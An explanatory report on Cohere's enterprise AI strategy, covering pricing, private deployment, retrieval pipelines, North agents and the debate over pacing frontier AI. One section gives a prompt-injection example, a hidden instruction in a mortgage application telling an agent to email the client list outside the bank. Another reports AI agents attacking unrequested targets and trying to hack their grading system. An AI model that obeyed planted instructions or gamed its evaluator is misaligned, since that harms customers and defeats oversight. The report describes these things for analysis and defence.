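# Cohere's enterprise-first strategy and how it differs from consumer-facing AI labs

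## What does Cohere sell, and how does it earn money without a consumer chatbot?

Cohere is a Canadian company that builds large language models and sells them to businesses and governments. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded it in Toronto in 2019. A large language model, or LLM, is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code or actions in response to a request. The most familiar product built on one is OpenAI's ChatGPT, but Cohere has no equivalent for the general public. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that Cohere's customers include Bell Canada, the banks RBC and TD, the Japanese technology group Fujitsu and the accounting firm PwC, and that it had 300 customers in October 2026, twenty times as many as a year earlier. That would mean only about 15 customers in autumn 2025, but the count presumably leaves out small accounts, since any developer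 can sign up to use Cohere's models.

The company grew out of research at Google. Gomez was a 20-year-old intern there in 2017, the Associated Press reported, when he and seven co-authors published the paper that introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's LLMs. They had built it to improve translation. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton then invited Gomez to Google's Toronto laboratory, where he met Frosst. In the First Time Founders podcast interview *Is Cohere the Next AI Powerhouse?* (2026), Frosst said they saw a business in transformers because a model trained on many language tasks outperformed programs trained on just one, which had previously worked best. A few companies could therefore train large general models, and everyone else could build on them. Frosst estimates that about ten companies can train such models.

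### The products

Training a model and running it are separate expenses. According to Frosst, engineers train the model first on text from the open web, then on conversations in which people rate its answers and write better ones, and then by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters based on scores for the answers it tries. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Every request uses computing power, so the cost of inference grows with the number of users, while the cost of training stays the same however many customers there are. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most providers charge by the token.

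Cohere's main text-generating models are called Command. It also sells two models for search, Embed and Rerank, and Cohere's *North 2* lists a search product, Compass, and a workplace platform, North. The search models matter for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, which answers from them and can cite them. An LLM trained on the web has no information about a bank's internal files, and RAG is the usual way to supply it. North adds agents, systems in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps, such as reading an email, looking up the client in a sales database and drawing up a table.

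### Three ways to charge

A company with a working model can sell subscriptions to the public. Most people use the typical consumer chatbot for free, and a better version costs about $20 a month. The provider still has to pay for the computing that free users consume. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, five of them pay $20 a month, and each person uses $1 of computing a month. The provider earns $100 and spends $100 on computing, so it loses money if the free users start asking longer questions.

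It can also sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. Cohere sells its Command models this way, charging different rates for the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model writes. On Amazon's cloud, AWS Marketplace's *Cohere Command R+ (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* lists one of the older models at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the billing example in Cohere's documentation, a request with 6,772 input tokens and 248 output tokens, would cost about 2.4 cents, more than four-fifths of it for the input. The provider's income and computing costs both rise with use.

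The third arrangement is a licence for private deployment, which means running the model on computers the customer controls, either its own machines or an isolated part of a cloud. The customer pays for the computing and also pays Cohere a fee for the software.

Cohere also sells an intermediate option, Model Vault, in which it runs machines reserved for a single customer and by default keeps neither prompts nor responses. It lists one instance of its Command A model at $40 an hour, or about $350,000 for a year of continuous running. Here Cohere's price includes the computing, but it doesn't vary with the number of requests, so the customer bears the risk of paying for idle machines.

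### Does a licence earn more?

Gomez told Goldman (2024), in *Meet Cohere, Canada’s AI ‘underdog’ that could soon be worth $5 billion*, that licensing models for private deployment brings "much higher margins for us, because we're not paying for that compute". Rivals' per-token prices, he said, include the cost of computing, so their approach requires a lot of capital. He added that because Cohere has no free chatbot users, it avoids much of the inference cost that OpenAI and Anthropic bear, at a time when the industry's spending on inference was overtaking its spending on training. In October 2025 he again claimed high margins, comparing them to those of an ordinary software business, and said that many others in the industry lose money on each customer (BetaKit, *Aidan Gomez says Cohere could IPO “soon” as company holds secondary sale*).

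Cohere declined to give figures to Goldman. The reasoning is sound within limits, but a high margin is not the same as a high profit. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

| | API seller | Licensor |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays the provider | $1.0m | $0.5m |
| Provider spends | $0.5m on computing | $0.05m on support |
| Provider keeps | $0.5m | $0.45m |
| Margin | 50% | 90% |

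The licensor has a much higher percentage margin but makes $50,000 less profit. Licensing doesn't save anyone money on computing either. If the licensor's customer spends $0.5m on its own machines, it pays $1.0m in total, the same as the API seller's customer.

The licensor needs much less capital. To serve ten such customers, the API seller needs $5m of computing, some of it probably before the customers arrive, while the licensor needs $0.5m for support staff. That is a considerable advantage for a start-up competing with Google, and probably the best reason for Cohere's choice.

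Cohere also has to pay for training its models. In *AI will make money sooner than you'd think*, a June 2024 interview for The Verge, Gomez said that doing what Cohere does costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If that means $200m, a low reading, the API seller in the example would need 400 customers to cover it, and the licensor would need about 445.

The licence therefore cannot sustain the business alone, and Gomez also argued for spending less on the models. He told Patel that Cohere might spend 20 percent of what some competitors spend on computing, because it concentrated on a few uses that companies want, RAG above all, and built models of a size they could afford to run. A trial with five users is cheap on any model, but he said the trouble starts when a manager shows the finance office what those five users cost and proposes serving ten million. Gomez put spending on trials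 at 3 to 5 percent of what the same work costs in full use, so a company that could move customers from trials to full use stood to gain a great deal.

The 20 percent is Gomez's estimate, and Cohere's plans have become more expensive since he gave it. In December 2025, Gomez was still presenting Cohere's lack of huge data-centre projects as a strength, Semafor reported. Ten months later, Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* reported that Cohere was raising money to build frontier models, which perform at or near the best general level available. Dina's account of the deal includes about $1.2 billion for computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. Licensing keeps the cost of inference off Cohere's books, but not the cost of training bigger models.

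Gomez's argument about margins applies only to the licensed part of the business. Cohere also sells by the token, through its own API and through Amazon, and on those sales someone other than the customer has to run the machines. Developers can also test its models for free within set limits.

### Selling on every cloud

Most large companies rent their computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, all of which also develop or finance language models. Cohere chose to sell its models on all three companies' clouds rather than tie itself to one in return for money and computing. By April 2024, Goldman reported, Cohere was describing its models as the only proprietary ones available on Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds.

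Gomez explained the choice to Patel from the buyer's side. He said a large retailer may spend half a billion or a billion dollars with one cloud provider, and needs a credible threat to move elsewhere to get a good price. It cannot make that threat if its software runs on only one cloud, and an independent model preserves its ability to switch. He cited as precedents Databricks and Snowflake, database companies that grew large without belonging to any of the clouds they run on. He thought cloud providers would have to offer Cohere's models because their customers would insist on it, and he called Microsoft a partner and a sales channel as well as a competitor.

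Cohere avoided an exclusive tie to any one company, but it has never been fully independent. Oracle, which runs a smaller cloud, was already an investor when Fortune (2023) reported that Oracle would use Cohere's technology to let its business customers build AI applications. The chipmaker Nvidia had also invested.

Two analysts told Goldman in 2024 that Cohere would lose sales by being available on every cloud. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner said cloud providers give their own models priority over other companies'. A developer with a close partnership gets customers more cheaply, because the cloud's sales staff do part of the work. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the Futurum Group, said Microsoft would lead with its own models or those of OpenAI and Mistral, Google with Gemini, and Amazon with its Titan models or Anthropic's. By their account, no cloud would recommend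 Cohere first. Gomez's reply to Patel, that customers will demand independent models, explains why the clouds list Cohere but not why their salespeople would mention it.

Both analysts still saw ways for Cohere to succeed. Newman thought that charging for software "has legs" and that serving only large companies could give Cohere an edge over start-ups that also pursue consumers. He advised it to specialise further, for instance in highly regulated industries that keep their AI on their own premises. Chandrasekaran suggested models for particular fields or tasks, if Cohere could find a large enough niche. He also suggested a product that companies could deploy quickly, for which Cohere could charge a premium, and a closer alliance with Oracle, whose business applications needed a built-in model.

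Cohere has since moved far in the direction Newman recommended. In its October 2026 funding announcement, Cohere (2026) calls itself a provider of sovereign AI (AI that a country or institution can run without a foreign provider's permission) "for regulated industries and governments". Its prominently named customers include banks and a telephone company. North is an attempt at the ready-made product Chandrasekaran had in mind. In September 2026, Cohere signed a merger agreement with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*).

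The analysts may still be right about the clouds. A model that Cohere installs on a bank's own machines doesn't have to compete for a place in Amazon's catalogue, so Cohere may have grown by avoiding that competition. Some of the demand also comes from Bell Canada, and Bell Ventures is one of the new investors Dina lists. That gives Bell reasons to buy that companies without a stake in Cohere lack.

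### What Cohere gives up

Without a consumer chatbot, Cohere earns no subscription income from individuals. Frosst told First Time Founders that nobody can pay $20 a month for Cohere's technology. Besides cost, he said this was because he thinks LLMs are most useful for desk work and less useful in people's private lives. If he is wrong, Cohere has no share of the consumer market. It avoids the inference cost of serving free users, but its rivals use that spending to find paying subscribers.

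Cohere's brand is also less well known than ChatGPT's. Goldman began her profile by supposing that readers might not have heard of the company. Employees who use a chatbot at home can ask for it at work, while Cohere has to win the same employers through a sales team. Cohere does benefit from the money its rivals spent making chat apps familiar, since Frosst describes its product North as, on the surface, a familiar kind of chat app.

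Usage data is harder to value. The host of First Time Founders observed that people who chat with an AI give its maker more material for training. Cohere lacks this material because it has no consumer chatbot and, Frosst says, deploys its models so that it cannot see the data customers put in. It can instead pay people to write example conversations, and Frosst says model-generated data is now a big component of training. These substitutes may be adequate for office tasks that Cohere can specify in advance, but they are less likely than usage data to reveal needs that nobody at Cohere has thought of.

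Gomez also sees a commercial benefit in staying out of the consumer market. He told Patel that a start-up that builds a consumer application on a rival AI lab's model may find that the lab is working on a similar application and copies its ideas. Cohere can promise not to do that. This promise matters most to software companies that sell to the public. A bank choosing a tool for its own staff has less reason to worry about being copied.

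Frosst told The Peak that Cohere is the only major AI provider to serve companies and governments exclusively. Its rivals sell to the public and also compete with Cohere for business customers. OpenAI was already the leading seller to corporate customers in 2024, by Goldman's account, and every other LLM developer was trying to get into the same market, with offers to adapt models to a company's own data.

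## How do Cohere's assistants and agents work inside a customer's own systems?

A bank that uses Cohere's models must choose where to run them. Cohere's *Deployment Options* lists the company's own API, the large clouds' AI services, an isolated part of a cloud, and the customer's own premises. Model Vault, which uses reserved machines, falls between the API and the private options.

| Option | Who holds the data | Who can see requests | Who can switch it off | Who patches it |
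|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's API | Cohere | Cohere | Cohere | Cohere |
| Cloud AI service | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Model Vault, standard | Cohere, by default only during processing | Cohere and the cloud provider, in principle | Cohere | Cohere |
| Model Vault, encrypted | Cohere, in a form it can't read | Customer only | Cohere | Cohere |
| Isolated cloud | Customer, on rented machines | Customer, and in principle the cloud provider | Customer or cloud provider | Customer |
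| On-premises | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The entries on switching off and on what a cloud provider could in principle see are inferences from who controls the machines. A contract may give either side further powers.

API customers depend on Cohere most. Cohere may use de-identified data from the models it hosts in limited circumstances, if the customer's settings and Cohere's terms allow it. Customers also lose access to a model when Cohere retires it. Cohere withdrew five older models on 4 April 2026, and requests for them now fail. The API for Command A+, released in May 2026, is free up to a usage limit, and Cohere directs production work to Model Vault.

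A standard vault protects data in transit and in storage, but not during processing. The encrypted version adds confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the machine's operator during processing. It also adds remote attestation, a signed proof of what software is running, which the customer can check before sending any data. According to Cohere's *Model Vault Overview*, only the customer can then see prompts and responses. So far encrypted vaults run only in the United States, which is awkward for a Canadian or European buyer that chose Cohere to keep its data at home.

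The customer manages the hardware and the software around the model when it runs in an isolated cloud or on the customer's own premises. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* calls the protection of an isolated cloud "somewhat less rigorous" than that of an on-premises system, presumably because another company still owns the machines. A customer can also air-gap on-premises machines, which means cutting them off from all outside networks.

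Cohere gives private customers a licence key, which they use to download the model and the software that runs it. Cohere can't remotely turn off a model on an air-gapped machine, though it could presumably refuse the customer later versions. The customer could also keep Command A+ without Cohere's consent, because anyone can download the open-weight model's trained parameters and its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use. A customer that fell out with Cohere would still lose technical support and updates to North.

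A customer that runs North itself, such as a bank, has to install each security update. *Cohere Release Notes*, Releasebot's collection of the company's own notices, reports that Cohere issued security fixes for three versions of North on 17 November 2026. They covered the system that checks users' identities, a feature called Tables, and weaknesses that testers had found in the enclosed environment where agents run code. Another release with security fixes had come out a week earlier. If the customer's machines are air-gapped, someone has to carry the files in. Until the customer installs the updates, it is running software with flaws that Cohere has made public.

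Buyers should also get the privacy terms for their own deployment in writing. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' policies, found that Cohere doesn't specify whether all its data commitments apply equally to shared and private deployments.

### Fitting a model on a few chips

A customer that runs a model itself has to buy or rent the chips, so Cohere designed Command A, released in March 2025, to need few of them. The 111-billion-parameter model runs on two Nvidia A100 or H100 chips. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report, presents this low requirement as particularly important for on-premises use. Competing models can need up to 32 chips, according to Cohere's own comparison, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Cohere releases a low-cost AI model that requires only two GPUs* (2025).

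The number of chips depends mainly on memory, because all the parameters have to fit. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so Command A needs 222 gigabytes, more than the 160 gigabytes that two H100s hold. At 8 bits, the parameters take 111 gigabytes and fit, so the two-chip figure depends on storing the model at lower precision.

An API provider can share its chips among thousands of customers, so few chips sit idle. A bank running a model for 500 users on its own chips can't do this, and it probably wants a second set in case the first fails. It would buy four chips for a model that needs two, or 64 for a model that needs 32, and most of those 64 would sit idle at night.

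Command A+ is nearly twice the size, with 218 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 25 billion of them for each token. That makes it faster but saves no memory, since the next token may need different parameters. For 4-bit precision, Cohere specifies two H100s or one B200, a newer Nvidia chip. LabIndex's *Command A Plus* gives the requirements at higher precision, and the memory figures below follow from the parameter count.

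| Precision | Memory for parameters | H100 chips | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 436 GB | 8 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 218 GB | 4 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 109 GB | 2 | 1 |

These requirements are for a single copy of the model. The remaining memory has to hold the documents and conversations the model is processing, so a bank with many simultaneous users needs more copies. Storing the model at 4 bits can also reduce accuracy, so a buyer planning to use two chips should test that version on its own work.

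### One question from a bank employee

Suppose a mortgage adviser asks, "Which income documents do we need from a self-employed applicant?" The answer is in the bank's lending policy, one file among perhaps a million.

Long before a user asks a question, Cohere's Parse model can turn scanned pages and tables into clean text, which software then splits into passages. Embed converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In Embed 5, the current version, a list has between 256 and 2,048 numbers.

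When the adviser asks the question, Embed converts it into a vector too, and the software looks for the passages with the closest vectors. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If every vector has length 1, the software calculates the cosine by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the question might be (0.8, 0.6), a passage from the lending policy (0.6, 0.8), and the canteen menu (−0.6, 0.8). The policy passage scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the menu scores 0. The software might keep the 50 passages with the highest scores.

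This first search is fast but crude, because Embed processed each passage before anyone asked the question. Rerank takes the question and a passage together and scores how relevant the passage is. Doing this for a million files would take too long, so Rerank scores only the shortlist. Cohere designed Rerank 5 so that scores are comparable across questions, which lets a customer set one cut-off for what goes to the language model. Rerank 5 can also pick out the relevant parts of a long document, which reduces the number of tokens the language model has to process.

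The software must also remove anything the adviser isn't allowed to open. Compass, Cohere's search product, applies each user's permissions to its index. If a system picks the ten best passages and then removes eight forbidden ones, the answer can draw on only two, and permitted passages further down the list are left out. Filtering during the search avoids this. Either way, the filtering has to happen before Command receives the text, since anything in a model's input can turn up in its answer.

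Command then writes the answer, with citations that the adviser can open. By this point there have been several chances for an error:

- Parse may take an income threshold from the wrong column of a table.
- The split may separate a rule from its exception, so that "two years of tax returns" arrives without the sentence about doctors who have just set up a practice.
- Embed may favour the 2023 policy over the 2026 one, because the wording is almost the same and similarity has nothing to do with which is in force.
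- The cut-off after Rerank may exclude the right passage, and Command may then fill the gap from its training.
- Command may receive the right passage and misstate it.

Citations help most with the last of these, if the adviser opens them. They don't help much with an outdated policy, because a citation to the 2023 document looks as good as one to its replacement.

In the best-known independent test of such systems, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools that use retrieval. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 percent of questions, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without retrieval. The products dated from 2024, Cohere's weren't among them, and a mortgage checklist is easier than case law. Today's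 models may well do better, but a bank shouldn't assume that connecting a model to its files makes the answers reliable.

### From Coral to North

Cohere introduced its first product of this kind, a "knowledge assistant" called Coral, to selected customers on 25 July 2023, according to Futurum Group's *Cohere Launches Coral, a New AI-Powered Knowledge Assistant*. Employees chatted with Coral, which could cite the documents behind its answers. It came with more than 100 ready-made connections to customer databases, search engines and other software, according to KMWorld's *Cohere unveils Coral, a knowledge assistant powered by Cohere’s Command Model*. That September, Cohere released a public version and gave developers an API for building similar assistants (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Coral is no longer on Cohere's product list, and North, which does the same work, appears to have replaced it.

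Cohere launched North in January 2025 and made it generally available that August, after large companies including RBC and Dell had tested it. North added agents to the question answering that Coral offered, and could also produce documents, tables and slideshows. Frosst pointed out that its answers come with both citations and the model's written reasoning, so that employees can check them (TechBriefly's *Cohere rolls out North for secure AI deployments* (2025)). The citations are the better check, because a model can write plausible reasoning that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

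Between those two dates, in May 2025, Cohere bought Ottogrid, a Vancouver start-up whose software automated market research. Users described a table or uploaded a list, such as a list of companies, and the software filled in more columns. Cohere didn't disclose the price. Two of Cohere's founders, Gomez and Zhang, had invested in Ottogrid, according to Daily Research News Online. Ottogrid planned to close its separate product after a transition period, and Cohere doesn't list it today. The technology was meant for North, and North's Tables feature may be based on it.

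North 2 followed on 5 October 2026. Riley (2026) writes in *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration* that Cohere rebuilt the orchestration, the software that takes an agent through a task step by step and stops for a person's approval where needed. For the mortgage adviser, an agent might collect an application from an email, look up the client, compare the documents with the lending policy, draft a letter asking for what is missing, and wait for the adviser to approve it.

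Each of those steps sends more text to the model, which is why North 2 also has spending caps. If a task takes ten steps, each step adds 5,000 tokens, and the agent sends the whole history every time, the model processes 275,000 input tokens, 55 times as many as for a single 5,000-token question. Administrators can now track consumption by user and by agent, set limits, and receive a warning before anyone reaches one. A bank that runs North on its own machines pays for its chips whether or not they are busy, so caps there mostly stop one department's agents from slowing down everyone else's.

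An agent's usefulness depends on the data it can access. North 2 connects to Slack, GitHub and Microsoft's file-sharing services, and in early 2027 it is due to connect to the data that large organisations keep with OpenText, a Canadian software company with about 120,000 business clients (McLauchlan (2026), in *Cohere and OpenText partner on Canadian agentic AI stack for enterprises*).

### Leaks that private deployment doesn't stop

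Running a model on a bank's own machines keeps the bank's data from Cohere, but it doesn't stop employees from seeing each other's data. If someone has left a folder of salaries open to all staff, a search tool that respects permissions will show it to any employee who asks about pay. The folder was already exposed, but few people would have come across it without the tool.

Agents add the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page. A model receives its user's request and the documents as one stream of tokens, and no known method reliably makes it ignore commands in the documents. A mortgage application sent to a bank might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, to email the client list to an outside address, and an agent that can read the list and send email might follow it. Air-gapping would block the email, but an ordinary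 on-premises installation wouldn't, since the bank itself loaded the document.

Data can also leave through tools the customer has switched on. In North, agents can search the web through outside providers such as Brave, and Cohere's *Crunchbase in North* describes a connection to a commercial company database. A web search for a takeover target reveals the bank's interest to the search provider, wherever the model is running. Cohere's *Private deployments* promises that Cohere has "zero access to the data you process", which can be true even when a search query goes to another company.

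North 2 screens for personal information and attempted prompt injection. Screening stops only the attacks it detects, so limits on what agents can do are probably more valuable. Since November 2026, users have been able to block any tool from changing or deleting things, or require it to ask for approval each time. North saves Outlook emails as drafts and never sends them, and it posts Slack messages only after the user approves each one. Approval is weaker than a block, because people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them. The 17 November release extended screening to answers produced in the background, which suggests that earlier versions did not check them.

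Cohere has bought two companies that work on software security. It signed a letter of intent to acquire AISLE on 15 October 2026 and completed the purchase on 13 November, when it also announced the acquisition of cubic. *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (Scott, 2026) reported that Cohere disclosed no terms for either deal. AISLE, whose 50 employees are joining Cohere, builds systems that find and repair unknown flaws in software, and its co-founder Ondrej Vlcek will run a new cybersecurity business. Cubic's software reviews code, and Cohere's own engineers will use it to catch mistakes. Cohere counts its merger with Aleph Alpha among four deals "completed" this year, although Scott described the merger as still in its final stages.

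Both purchases should help Cohere find flaws like the ones it fixed in November, though the customer still has to install the fixes. Prompt injection is a harder problem because it exploits the way language models work, and there may be no faulty code to repair. Progress on it would have to come from the team that trains Cohere's models. Another AISLE founder, Stanislav Fort, will join that team and lead research on AI security.

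### Results from customers

It is harder to establish how well this works for customers. Cohere advertises that CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing for AI, used North to "transform its customer support in 90 days". The figure comes only from Cohere and its customer, and it measures how long the project took. A bank considering the same purchase would want to know how many requests the agents resolved without help, how many answers were wrong, and how well the support team had performed before. The University of Toronto has signed a multi-year partnership with Cohere, but its announcement, *U of T partnership with Cohere sets the stage for responsible AI*, describes plans rather than results.

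Cohere's test scores are more specific, though they come from simulations. Command A+ completed 85 percent of the tasks in τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates a phone company's technical support, up from 37 percent for its predecessor. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, it completed 25 percent, up from 3 percent. LabIndex lists both results as Cohere's own. They suggest that agents built on the model can handle well-defined support work much better than a year earlier, but would still fail at most open-ended technical jobs.

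## How do Cohere's views on AGI, safety and national control differ from those of the largest labs?

OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, has similar ambitions but warns more forcefully about the risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", Semafor reported. He thought it plausible, though not inevitable, that AI would seize power, that autocratic states would use it for repression, or that individuals would use it to make biological weapons.

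Cohere's leaders have mostly treated such warnings as a distraction. Before the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Gomez told The Guardian that extinction risk deserved study but distracted public policy from more immediate dangers such as misinformation. Frosst, a critic of the industry's preoccupation with AGI, told The New York Times in 2025 that today's technology wasn't enough to reach it, because predicting the next word is very different from what people do. In The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026), Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, gave the company's slogan as "ROI over AGI", where ROI stands for return on investment. She said that some people had scared the public about AI instead of explaining its real risks, such as those to jobs, data privacy and the security of infrastructure.

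A month later, Gomez seemed to say that AGI had already arrived. Asked about it in Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026), he answered "in many respects, yes", and said that AI could exceed human abilities on more or less any problem developers pointed it at. He also said that the last tenth of what companies want from AI would take a decade or more of technical work. Both claims can be true if AGI just means a capable, general-purpose system, which is a weaker standard than OpenAI's. His concern was unemployment, for which he suggested retraining and perhaps guaranteed jobs.

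Pineau's complaint about hypothetical scenarios became less convincing that summer, when a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading their work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and says similar but less severe ones had happened at other companies, including his own. He concedes that the damage was minimal. His fear that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months is a forecast, but he bases it on a loss of control that did happen.

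### Slowing down together

Amodei published that essay in September 2026 to argue that the labs should improve their models more slowly. He cited the incident and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, which he thought could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

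The second step is the contentious one. Suppose two labs would each spend six months on extra safety work if the other did the same. If only one does, its rival releases a better model, takes its customers and spends the revenue on training the next one. Each lab therefore has a reason to skip the work, even if both would rather do it. A binding agreement would solve the problem, but competition law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

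Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let labs hold safety talks. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within a day that the industry should pace itself, and promised to give evaluators the same access. The European Union couldn't grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

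Gomez replied on 13 September with an essay on Cohere's website, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He grants that AI needs guardrails and says that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving, a more worried position than he took in 2023. But he objects to a few Silicon Valley companies writing the rules and setting the pace for everyone else, which he calls a cartel, and he offers two precedents.

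One is the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold, and it recognised three agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. The companies issuing the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies, and they later gave top grades to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

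This comparison applies best to Amodei's evaluators, who will have the same reason to be lenient if the labs choose and pay them and the government recognises only those few. Amodei cites the supervisor who works inside a bank as a precedent, but a bank supervisor answers to a public authority. Gomez's remedy of wider participation may not be enough, because who pays the evaluators probably matters more than how many there are. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), found that the two dominant agencies' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting default as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share.

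Gomez's other precedent is the exemption from competition law that European car makers obtained in 1985. They argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them. The European Commission loosened that control in 2002, partly by giving independent garages better access to technical information. The car makers' argument resembles that of a lab that cites safety to justify controlling who may build on its models or supply its customers.

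Neither precedent was a cartel in the strict sense. The agencies graded other companies' bonds, and the car exemption covered each manufacturer's dealings with its own dealers. Amodei's second step is closer to a cartel than either, because competitors would jointly limit their progress. Its purpose may still be good, and calling it a cartel doesn't settle whether the labs could make their models safe without such an agreement. Gomez's essay is strongest on who should make the rules and weaker on the incentive to race.

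It isn't clear that the labs need an antitrust waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already allows such cooperation or whether regulators should give clearer guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a "ruse". Sharing test results is easier to defend in court than agreeing on release dates, so the labs' legal risk depends on how much they want to coordinate.

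### Who would gain from a slower pace?

Anthropic had much to gain from slowing the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it was winning and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the concern for safety is sincere, but that slower progress would also ease several business problems that rapid improvement has caused the labs. A cartel would still be hard to hold together. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to join one, and any lab that stayed out could overtake those that slowed down.

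Cohere has commercial reasons both to support the plan and to oppose it. A slower frontier would give it time to catch up, but common standards cost a small company more in proportion to its revenue, and Cohere sells itself as the alternative to the companies Gomez was attacking. In the same week, it agreed terms with Aleph Alpha and was reportedly close to raising $2 billion to $3 billion (Nichols, *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips* (2026)). Two days after publishing his essay, Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that people should be alarmed whenever a chief executive asks for antitrust law to be relaxed for his own benefit (L'Écho de Laval, *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026)). He has himself asked democratic governments to concentrate their support on a few AI "champions", and Cohere is an obvious candidate.

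Later events supported part of Gomez's case. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the "morally binding" commitment that company executives signed at the White House on 29 September left audits to their own boards and gave no public authority the power to impose sanctions. That is close to the self-regulation Gomez had warned of. In November, however, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. A law passed by elected politicians largely answers the charge that the labs want to write the rules privately, though they would still have great influence over its technical content.

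The two sides are closer than the word "cartel" implies. Gomez said that leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in June had largely agreed that democracies should coordinate on standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' proposal for common standards, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards can be enforced. Cohere could support that without abandoning any position in Gomez's essay.

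### Sovereign AI and the June 2026 withdrawal

Gomez also differs from the largest labs on who controls a model after it is sold. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October account. Foreign customers had done nothing wrong, but for almost three weeks they could not restore their access.

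The episode strongly supported Cohere's sales pitch. Gomez, who was at the G7 summit in France that week, told Europeans that they risked "total technological irrelevance" without sovereign capabilities (eNCA's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026)). On Newcomer Pod he contrasted Cohere's practice of installing models on a customer's machines with an API "which I can switch off and then you lose access". He thought APIs were fine for start-ups, but not for banks, hospitals, power grids or defence. Cohere also sells an API, and the customers who use it are as exposed to a decision by Cohere or the Canadian government as Anthropic's customers were to one made in Washington.

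Many products are labeled "sovereign" because they store data in the right country. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Gomez (2026) says this is not enough and proposes three tests, which can also be applied to Cohere's own on-premises product.

| Gomez's test | What the customer controls | What it still needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the model | Adapting it, and deciding when to update | New versions and security fixes from Cohere |
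| Control of data | Storage and access | Outside search services, if it uses them |
| Continuity if a provider shuts down | The installed model keeps running | Replacement chips, technical support |

An on-premises customer would have had no interruption during the June withdrawal, but it is more vulnerable over several years because it depends on chips from American companies. Cohere has no plans to make chips and works with Nvidia and AMD, whose most advanced products have been subject to US export controls since 2022. An export ban wouldn't stop a bank from using the chips it already has, but the bank couldn't easily replace them or buy more. With private deployment, service would therefore decline slowly instead of stopping suddenly, which would give the customer time to find another supplier.

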